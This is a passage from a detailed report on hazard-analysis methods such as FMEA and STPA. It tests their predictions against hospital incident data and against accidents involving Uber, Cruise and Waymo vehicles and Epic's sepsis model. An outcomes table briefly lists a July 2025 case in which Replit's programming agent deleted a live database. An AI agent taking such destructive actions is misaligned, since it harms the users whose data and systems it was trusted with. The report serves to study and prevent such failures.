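Neither of the hospital teams in England listed an omitted dose, the failure that staff there reported most often, so the teams shared at least one blind spot. The high agreement in Sri Lanka could mean that the two lists were nearly complete, but pharmacists with the same training and facilitator would probably have produced similar lists even if both were incomplete.

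The estimate can also be too high. For example, if a software engineer lists mostly software failures and a supervisor lists mostly failures in the control room, their lists will hardly overlap, even if both are thorough. But when two similar teams produce lists with little overlap, there is good reason to keep looking. A large overlap is weak evidence that the search is finished.

For the shuttle, the makers could have two people each spend a morning listing failures before the first joint meeting. At least one of them should come from outside the design team. This takes little time, and it has to come first because nobody can work out after the meeting what each person would have thought of alone.

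Outside readers can also help, although they are hard to recruit. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health professionals from outside the teams to comment on the finished analyses, and only three replied. One pointed out that the teams had overlooked failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age.

### A language model as an assistant

A language model can produce a further list of hazards within minutes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chat program that recommends hiking trails and itself relies on a language model. GPT-4o suggested who had an interest in the program, what they could lose, and which hazards could lead to each loss. It listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of people, and analysing all the losses cost less than two dollars. GPT-4o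 then merged the hazards into 50 under a person's supervision.

Hong and colleagues say that without this procedure they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as that the program might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The analysis also exposed a weakness in one of their own remedies, a planned dashboard for monitoring the program. They had not ensured that anyone would check it regularly or keep responding after too many alerts.

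Other items are less useful. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard. This is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state, and a team that accepts it has chosen a solution before describing the problem. The large number of items also shifts work from writing to reading. At one minute each, the 1,159 hazards would take one person about 19 hours to read. The model suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard. Hong and colleagues pursued them for only three hazards, and still relied on people to judge which suggestions were relevant and important.

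This was a worked example in a position paper, with no comparison group, so it gives no rate of correct, useless or missed items. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of 2026, so newer ones may do better. To measure the benefit, researchers would need a system whose failures are already known, and some teams would work with a model and others without. The researchers would have to count the failures each team missed as well as those it listed, because a model that doubles the length of a list may add only familiar failures.

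It would be a mistake to put a model's list into the overlap formula as if it came from an independent second team, because the model has probably learned from the same published hazard lists and accident reports as the engineers. Two copies of one model would be even less independent, and their agreement could easily look like completeness. People would do better to write their own lists first and then ask the model what they have left out. If they see its fluent list first, they may spend the meeting editing it.

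### Which method for which system

The comparisons do not identify a best method, so the choice depends mainly on where the danger lies.

| Main concern | Method to start with | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| One component with well-defined outputs, such as the pedestrian detector | FMEA | Combinations of failures, and harm from correct outputs |
| One unacceptable event behind several safeguards, such as not braking for a person | Fault tree | Other unacceptable events, and common causes that nobody listed |
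| Commands between programs and people, such as the supervisor's "proceed" | STPA | Probabilities and an order of priority |
| A sensor exposed to weather and changing light | HAZOP guide words | Conditions that no parameter describes |
| A language model that runs commands | STPA on a short list of permitted tools, with a list of known attacks | New kinds of attack |

A second analysis may add as much with a different team as with a different method. In the car study, STPA added 11 hazards to the 19 that FMEA had found, counted without duplicates. In the English hospitals, a second team using the same method added 33 failures to the first team's 50. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that a company using only one method may still benefit from a second team.

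### Signs of a weak analysis

A customer or inspector who did not take part in the analysis can still learn much from its documents. A list of only familiar failures is a bad sign. In *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, radiotherapy staff with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from their daily routine. Such a list may be correct, but the staff would have known most of it without an analysis. For an AI component, a reader should look for at least one entry in which nothing is broken and one in which the component's output is correct but the system still does harm.

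The causes listed in an analysis should be specific enough to act on. In the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues, 17 of the 21 rows list a software defect as a cause, and every remedy is a test or a review. A programmer reading such a row learns to be careful but not what to change. The organisers of the radiotherapy seminar likewise had to revise or supplement remedies that participants described unclearly. A better row for the shuttle would include the low sun, the missing photographs and the speed to which the planner should slow the shuttle.

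The record should also show some disagreement among the analysts. If it has only one set of scores and no note of who proposed what, the group may have followed its most senior member. The list of participants should include someone who operates the system and someone who did not design it. If a score falls after a remedy, the record should include a measurement that supports the lower score. A whole column of RPNs just below the threshold for action suggests that the team chose its scores to stay under it.

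The most telling sign is that the analysis changed nothing in the design. An inspector can ask the shuttle's makers for the design before and after the analysis, and for one change that resulted from it. The inspector can also pick a feature the makers added late, such as the "proceed" command, and look for it in the tables. If it is missing, the makers analysed an earlier version of the vehicle than the one they intend to put on the street.

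## Comparing the predicted failures with incident reports

Analysts can test a list of predicted failures by counting how many of the incidents that staff report appear on it. This test is more direct than comparing the list with another team's. Four hospital studies used it on an FMEA of how staff prescribe drugs or plan and deliver radiotherapy. The studies show how well teams foresee failures in their own work, which may differ from how well they foresee the failures of an AI component.

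### Four hospital lists

Shebl and colleagues searched the incident database of the English hospital trust where two teams had analysed the use of two antibiotics. They found 52 reports from January 2006 to January 2009 and excluded 30 that were outside the scope of the analysis, such as those about children or patients on dialysis. Of the remaining 22 incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two involved a drug chart that gave the wrong route for the medicine.

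In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) used FMEA to list 63 failure modes in planning a form of radiotherapy at the University of Washington. The department's reporting system, then two and a half years old, contained 33 relevant near misses, 13 of which were not on the list. The researchers calculated that the FMEA had missed 17% of actual failure modes, or 13 out of 76, but that total includes 43 predicted failures that nobody had reported. The FMEA missed 39% of the near misses that staff did report.

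Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy with 38 incident reports from a two-year period in which the centre treated 750 patients. Their list did not cover 13 of the reported incidents. Six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two, staff failed to take a weekly image, and in one, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer called rare and unpredictable.

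Only Kornek and colleagues, at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, followed new incidents. They displayed 23 failure modes from an existing FMEA as buttons on reporting screens, and staff could press the one that matched an incident or open a new issue. From September 2022 to mid-December 2023, staff submitted 304 reports. The team judged 133 relevant to the FMEA, mainly because the error could have exposed a patient to unintended radiation. Of these, 91 matched a listed failure mode. The other 42 led the team to add 16 more failure modes.

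| Study | Failures listed | Relevant reports | On the list | Missed | Incidents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 50 by each of two teams | 22 | 13 | 9 (41%) | Past |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 | 13 (39%) | Past |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 | 13 (34%) | Past |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 | 42 (32%) | New |

### What the teams overlooked

Many of the missed incidents involved staff doing something late or not at all. Omitted doses, delays, appointment problems and missed images account for 18 of the 22 incidents missed in the two British studies. In Erlangen, four of the 16 added failure modes cause delays, and in a fifth, a planner forgets to include the treatment couch in the plan.

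Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their meeting concentrated on wrong actions and gave little thought to omitted ones. They also suspect that scoring discouraged people from listing delays, because a delay often has no measurable physical effect even when it distresses the patient. They suggest asking what ensures that somebody performs each step.

STPA and the car industry's list of failure types both already prompt analysts to consider missing and late actions. Teams using those prompts might have found the omitted doses, but none of the four studies tested this.

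The studies disagree about how serious the missed failures were. Yang and colleagues found that their missed failures ranked in the lower half by RPN and were significantly less severe than those on the list. But an earlier conference abstract on the same work, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), places the 13 events in the middle half of the ranking and reports that three of them were rated severe or critical in the reporting system. Gilmore and Rowbottom also found that the failures they had missed scored low, but in Erlangen the RPNs of the added failure modes did not differ noticeably from those of the original ones. Kornek and colleagues think this may be because they selected reports in a way that kept minor problems out of the FMEA.

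The highest-ranked addition in Erlangen, with an RPN of 320, was a clerical error. If an administrator mistypes a returning patient's details, the existing record doesn't appear, and the administrator creates a second one. Doctors may then plan new radiation without knowing about the earlier treatment. Staff reported this seven times, and there was no standard check for duplicates.

Another addition concerns a deep-learning model that the department used in research to outline tumours on CT scans. On a follow-up scan, the model marked a metastasis that doctors had already treated and brought under control. The team added a failure mode in which the model outlines normal tissue as a target because unhealthy tissue resembles a tumour. This can happen even when the model is not broken. The team's remedy was to have someone double-check every metastasis the model detects. The original analysis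 had not included this failure, and the team learned of it from a report, though a single entry is not enough to calculate a rate.

### Why the four shares cannot be combined

In the four studies, the FMEAs missed between 32% and 41% of the incident reports. These figures are close partly because of how each study happened to count, so they are weak evidence that an FMEA misses about a third of what goes wrong.

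In Erlangen, 68 of the 91 matching reports concerned a single failure mode, in which an organ that the radiation should spare was missing from the outlines, or was labelled or drawn wrongly. Without those reports, the list covered only 23 of 65. The FMEA had foreseen 17 of the 31 near misses, and the same failure mode made up an even larger share of these, 14 of the 17. The FMEA had foreseen only 3 of the 17 near misses that involved other failures. The list included 41% of the failure modes that occurred, since the reports involved 11 from the original list and 16 new ones.

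A hospital can count reports to estimate how often an incident will be a familiar one (68% here), and count types to judge how complete its list is.

The number of matches also depends on how detailed the list of failure modes is. Gilmore and Rowbottom recorded "planner produces undeliverable plan" as one failure mode, although many different mistakes could cause it. Three reports matched it. They note that published FMEAs of radiosurgery, another form of radiotherapy, list from 86 to 409 failure modes. A coarse list will match more incidents than a detailed one but give staff less idea of what to change.

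Whether a shuttle incident counts as foreseen can depend on who matches it to the FMEA. Suppose one row lists the detector missing a person at the kerb because of low sun, and the remedy is to add photographs taken against the sun. A year later the detector misses a man at the kerb in spray. Someone who compares only the failure modes will count the incident as foreseen, while someone who also compares the causes will count it as unforeseen. The photographs would not have helped the man. If the remedy had instead been to program the shuttle to slow down for any upright object of human size, it would have protected him even though the row listed the wrong cause. A stricter count would therefore treat an incident as foreseen only if the safeguards proposed in the matching row would have stopped it.

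The person who matches incident reports to predicted failures already knows what happened, which makes a vague prediction look more accurate than it was. In the lung study, the same physicist drafted the list of predictions, led the meeting and matched the reports. The comparison would be fairer if two people who did not write the list matched the reports separately and published how often they disagreed.

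Another problem with using past incidents is that team members may remember them. Someone who lists a failure because they recall it from last year hasn't predicted it, so three of the four studies may overstate how well teams predict failures. Memory is evidently also unreliable, as the omitted doses in England show.

New incidents avoid this problem, but the Erlangen reporting screens made the listed failures easier to report than the others. Prevention lowers the count of confirmed predictions, because a failure that a team foresees and prevents produces no report. Twelve of the 23 original failure modes in Erlangen never appeared in a report. For eight of them the team had expected at most one occurrence a year, so 15 months without a report is unsurprising. Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether the other four were absent because the safeguards worked or because nobody reported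 them.

Finally, incident reports are a small and uneven sample of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems contained only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. In the lung study, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports and doctors submitted none, although doctors decide whom to treat and where to aim the radiation. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* also warns that the number of reported incidents does not always reflect outcomes.

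Very few of the reports involved serious harm. The antibiotic incidents caused minor harm or none, the Washington reports were all near misses, and only four of the 38 lung incidents reached the level of a minor radiation incident. Erlangen had six adverse events, and its FMEA had foreseen five of them, but with so few events the true share it could foresee might be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The studies therefore give evidence mostly about everyday errors and very little about the rare, severe failures that justify much of the effort of an FMEA.

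### How well the teams judged frequency

The same records can be used to test the occurrence scores. In the antibiotic study, the teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days was rated "rare" in the database. Shebl and colleagues also found little relationship between a failure's score and the number of reports about it.

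This does not show that the teams were wrong. A failure that occurs once a month will occur 36 times in three years. If staff report 1% of those occurrences, the database will probably contain no report of the failure, and at 6% it will contain only about two. The ratings in the database are also opinions, given by people who had just seen an incident end without much harm. The paper reports correlations between the two sets of ratings of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for frequency, and calls both insignificant. A correlation of 0.77 would normally be significant with as few as eight pairs, so these numbers may be mislabeled p-values.

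Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that their team's frequency scores were too high, given how few reports there were. That may be true of some scores, but a low number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that errors were rare. The team gave positioning errors of less than 5 millimetres a frequency score of 9, which means that they occur 2% to 5% of the time. Among 750 patients, that would be at least 15 errors even if staff positioned each patient only once. Yet 18 of the 25 matching reports concerned five other failure modes, so at most seven concerned these positioning errors. Staff probably don't notice most errors of this size, or don't think them worth reporting.

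The other example suggests the opposite. The lung team gave a score of only 3 to the failure in which a doctor chooses an unsuitable dose or schedule, but four reports described it, or about 0.5% of patients. The Radiation Planning Assistant's analysts gave a 6 to a rate just below 0.5%. If the two scales are comparable, the lung team's score was too low, and any unreported cases would mean it should have been even higher.

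Kornek and colleagues used a formal method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each report, it compares how probable the reports so far would be at the rate the experts chose and at the next higher rate on the scale. Suppose the shuttle's makers expect 4 false stops a year and the next step on their scale is 12. If the stops occur independently, then after k reports in t years the ratio of the two probabilities is

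3ᵏ × e^(−8t).

With a 10% limit on each kind of error, as in Erlangen, the makers raise the score when the ratio exceeds 9 and keep it when the ratio falls below 1/9. Six reports in half a year give a ratio of about 13, so they raise the score. One report gives 0.05, so they keep the score. Three reports give 0.5, which is between the two thresholds, so they have to wait.

In Erlangen the test changed one score. The experts had expected a missing or mislabelled organ several times a year, but after ten months the reports showed that it occurred at least once a month. The new score may still be too low, since 68 reports in about 15 months is more than four a month, but the team had decided to raise a score by only one step at a time. The team never lowered a score, because a lack of reports might only mean that people had stopped reporting. The other failure modes had too few reports to change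 their scores.

The hospital concluded that it could not verify most occurrence scores from local reports. Kornek and colleagues propose counting successes automatically instead, for example by having a program check how often staff finish the outlines on time. This is easier with software, because the shuttle can log every hard stop without anyone filling in a form. But as the retraining example showed, the log has no entry for a person whom the detector missed and who stayed at the kerb.

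### Driving records without the makers' lists

A researcher repeating the hospital test on an automated vehicle would need a dated list of predicted failures and a record of what later happened to the same vehicle. Manufacturers have the lists, but the public gets only the record of what happened. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses fault trees, STPA and FMEA, as well as its own hazard analysis for the software that decides how the vehicle behaves. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report collisions and disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver.

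The study by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, was close to the hospital test. They used reports of 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from 144 vehicles, which drove about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2016. The manufacturers had not disclosed their designs, so the researchers drew an STPA control structure from technical documents. They then used a program to sort the disengagements by keywords and placed the failures on the diagram.

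Of the autonomous vehicle disengagements, 64% were attributed to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. Most of the rest came from computer hardware and ordinary software, including crashed programs and overloaded processors. A list of predicted failures that covered only the learned components would have missed about a third of the disengagements.

The 64% probably covers fewer vehicles than it seems to. The published breakdown by manufacturer omits Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, and nearly all of Tesla's disengagements have an unknown cause. The other four companies in the breakdown, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, account for only 1,431 disengagements, or 27% of the total. The average of their percentages, weighted by disengagements, is almost exactly 64%.

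The study's larger weakness as a test of prediction is that outsiders drew the diagram and used causes as broad as "incorrect or untimely inference", which would fit nearly every error of a learned component. Many reports are also too brief for a finer match. In one, Nissan wrote little more than that the vehicle did not detect the car in front. An analyst can file this under perception, but cannot tell whether it matches a row about low sun or spray.

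*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes several other studies of the California reports. These studies look for root causes, factors that contribute to crashes, and links between crashes and disengagements. Their findings are useful for writing the next list of predicted failures, but the studies do not test an earlier list against the reports.

Using a vehicle with public software would remove one obstacle, because an independent team could analyse its actual design. The team could publish its list of predicted failures before a series of test drives, and someone else could then compare the list with the disengagements. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) study disengagements of a research vehicle whose software is based on Autoware, an open-source driving system.

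### Incident databases and lists of AI risks

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, make the largest comparison between stated risks and recorded harms. They took the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which they treat as the researchers' view, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. The table shows each category's share of the risks or incidents in each source.

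| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures and limits (37%), which made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, respectively. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers' concerns are justified but that both groups neglect malicious use and misinformation, which depend on how people use a model.

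This comparison cannot show how many incidents anyone foresaw, because it compares shares of categories rather than individual events. If a developer lists one risk of fraud and nine of bias, fraud makes up only 10% of the list, but the developer has still foreseen it. A list can also have the right share for a category without containing any of the events that happened. One model card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". Somebody could match that to a scam that used a faked video, but the entry would hardly have helped anyone prevent the scam.

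The developers' percentages also partly reflect how often risk sections are copied. Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. The comparison counts every copy, so the risk section of one popular model can count for more than hundreds of original sections. The incidents also involve different systems from the models on Hugging Face, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray.

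Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the incidents. In a test on risks that people had already sorted, it chose the same category as they did 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and technical failures, and some were borderline cases because the categories overlap. Sorting errors could explain much of the difference between 17% and 22% for malicious use, but probably not the difference between 4% and 22%. We can therefore reasonably conclude that developers write too little about misuse, but the comparison doesn't show how well any particular team predicts the failures of its own system.

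Microsoft at least published its list of failure modes for software agents before the year of attacks that tested it. But its own attackers produced the incidents, so the result is better evidence about weaknesses that a skilled opponent can find than about errors in ordinary use.

The company whose language model runs commands on its servers could repeat the hospital test, because it has both the list of predicted failures and the logs. It would have to save a dated copy of its FMEA before the model starts work, then record every wrong command, including those that a permission check blocked. Counting the blocked commands would solve the problem Erlangen had with its twelve unreported failures, because the company could see from the logs which predicted errors still occurred and which safeguards stopped them.

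## Accidents and outages that analysis before deployment did not prevent

The incidents in the hospital studies were mostly minor. Accident investigators study single events with worse outcomes, and some can obtain a company's internal documents, so their reports can show what the company knew about a failure beforehand and how it responded.

The cases fall into five groups. In the first four, the company did no adequate analysis, did not list the failure in its analysis, listed it but rated it too low, or listed it but had a safeguard that failed. In the fifth, the analysis is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the other four applies.

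| Case | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, March 2018 | A pedestrian died | No adequate analysis |
| Cruise driverless taxi, San Francisco, October 2023 | A pedestrian suffered serious injuries | Analysis not public |
| Waymo taxis and school buses, before the 2025 software fix | Cars illegally passed stopped buses | Analysis not public |
| Waymo taxis and school buses, after the fix | The same | Listed, but the safeguard failed |
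| Waymo taxis in a power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | Stalled cars blocked traffic and an ambulance | Listed, but the safeguard failed |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Missed cases and many false alerts | Analysis not public |
| Replit's programming agent, July 2025 | The agent deleted a live database | Analysis not public |

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the software's label for the woman and its prediction of her path at each moment.

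| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
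| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, so it did not predict that she would cross the road. The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have used her movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

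The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to act during that second, but the software gave her no alert. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

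Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7, but police tests showed that the car could reach about 9 on that road. Immediate full braking could therefore have only just stopped the car in time. During the wait, the car travelled about 19 of the 22 metres.

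Two other safeguards might have prevented the death. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The second safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work.

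The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The company's automated driving group had no safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager. Yet its instructors used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings, and operators said they encountered such pedestrians routinely. The company knew about the hazard but had not designed the software to deal with it.

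Standard methods would very probably have identified this failure. The shuttle's FMEA table has a row for a label that changes from frame to frame, and an analyst using STPA would have asked when braking could come too late. A fault tree would have shown how much depended on the operator once the Volvo system was off. The operator training is better evidence than these reconstructions because it predates the crash.

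Uber's own reanalysis is weaker evidence because it used software that the company's engineers had spent months changing in response to the crash. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

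The taxi slowed slightly just before it hit the woman at about 30 km/h. Carrier Management (2024) describes what followed. She fell, and most of her body was outside the lidar's view. The left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The taxi drove on at up to 12 km/h and dragged her about 6 metres, according to Smart Cities Dive.

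Two more errors contributed. The software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it tried to pull over unnecessarily. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors, so these were functional insufficiencies rather than hardware faults.

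Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first accident. Analysts could still have foreseen the dragging, since a car can trap a person underneath it in an ordinary road accident. Pulling over was a safeguard meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. An analyst using STPA would have asked when the command to pull over is dangerous, and one answer is when a person is under the car. A fault tree for "the car hits a pedestrian" could have missed this danger, because its top event happens before the dragging begins.

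Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reanalyzed the accident using a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which mainly concerns who knew what and when, and a redacted version of Exponent's analysis (Koopman 2024). He concludes, among other safety lessons, that the car needs an accurate picture of the scene after a collision and that a simple rule for bringing it to a safe stop is inadequate when the situation is complicated.

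Both reports came from firms that Cruise had hired. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise's hazard analysis from before the crash is not public. It may have omitted the possibility of a person under the car, rated the danger too low, or relied on a detector that failed.

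### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Georgia, like Texas, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned of the incident from the media. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document that opened its investigation in October, lists only that report. More reports followed, with the school district in Austin, Texas, documenting 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recording six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

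Waymo's cars could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its signals were still active. This corresponds to STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action, in which a correct command ends too soon. Any analyst working through the traffic rules would also have considered school buses. Waymo has not published its hazard analyses, so outsiders can't check how it rated this failure.

Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and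 the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally too.

This resembles the "proceed" command in the shuttle example. The car had stopped correctly, but the human check led it to act wrongly. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report does not describe what the worker could see. Waymo could make its cars ignore a "No" while their software detects flashing lights, but a car that mistook another vehicle's lights for a bus's might then stay stopped in the road indefinitely.

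Talk1370 reported that the NTSB had added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Part of the increase in reports may reflect closer attention from schools and journalists. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

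### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, and wait until they get an answer. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

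Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

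Waymo's account and the city's differ in places. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first hours of the power cut, but at about 2.20 p.m. firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four. The city says its records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than documenting stalled cars.

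Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and built a safeguard, but the safeguard depended on workers whom many cars could need at the same moment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the workers can answer 1,200 questions an hour and that 800 cars normally ask one question each per hour. If a power cut makes each car ask three, 2,400 questions arrive each hour. After half an hour about 600 are waiting, and a new question takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. (The real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, because a waiting car asks nothing new.)

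An FMEA of a single car could rate a late answer as minor, since one car waiting at a junction is a nuisance. The failure becomes severe when a power cut makes hundreds of cars wait at once. An analyst would have to draw the whole fleet, the remote workers and the hotline in one control structure to see this. Koopman made a similar distinction in Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" and saying that the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

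Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge. The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen. City officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars in the months before Waymo was approved for commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Given these records, the overloaded hotline seems more foreseeable than the exact course of events on the roads.

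At a public hearing, Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that San Francisco's emergency crews too often had to move its cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Neither measure covers every cause of a mass stall. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks, and several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning. Some took three to four hours to remove, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

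### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version, which is no longer current, did worse in use than Epic had reported, and the case is well documented.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was correct. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Epic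 had reported 76% to 83%. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

The model's use of doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input may partly explain the gap. Such an order often means the doctor already suspects sepsis, so the model can appear accurate without giving an early warning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell close to chance when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised the illness.

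Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan results therefore do not apply to the new version, and each hospital's retrained copy needs its own test.

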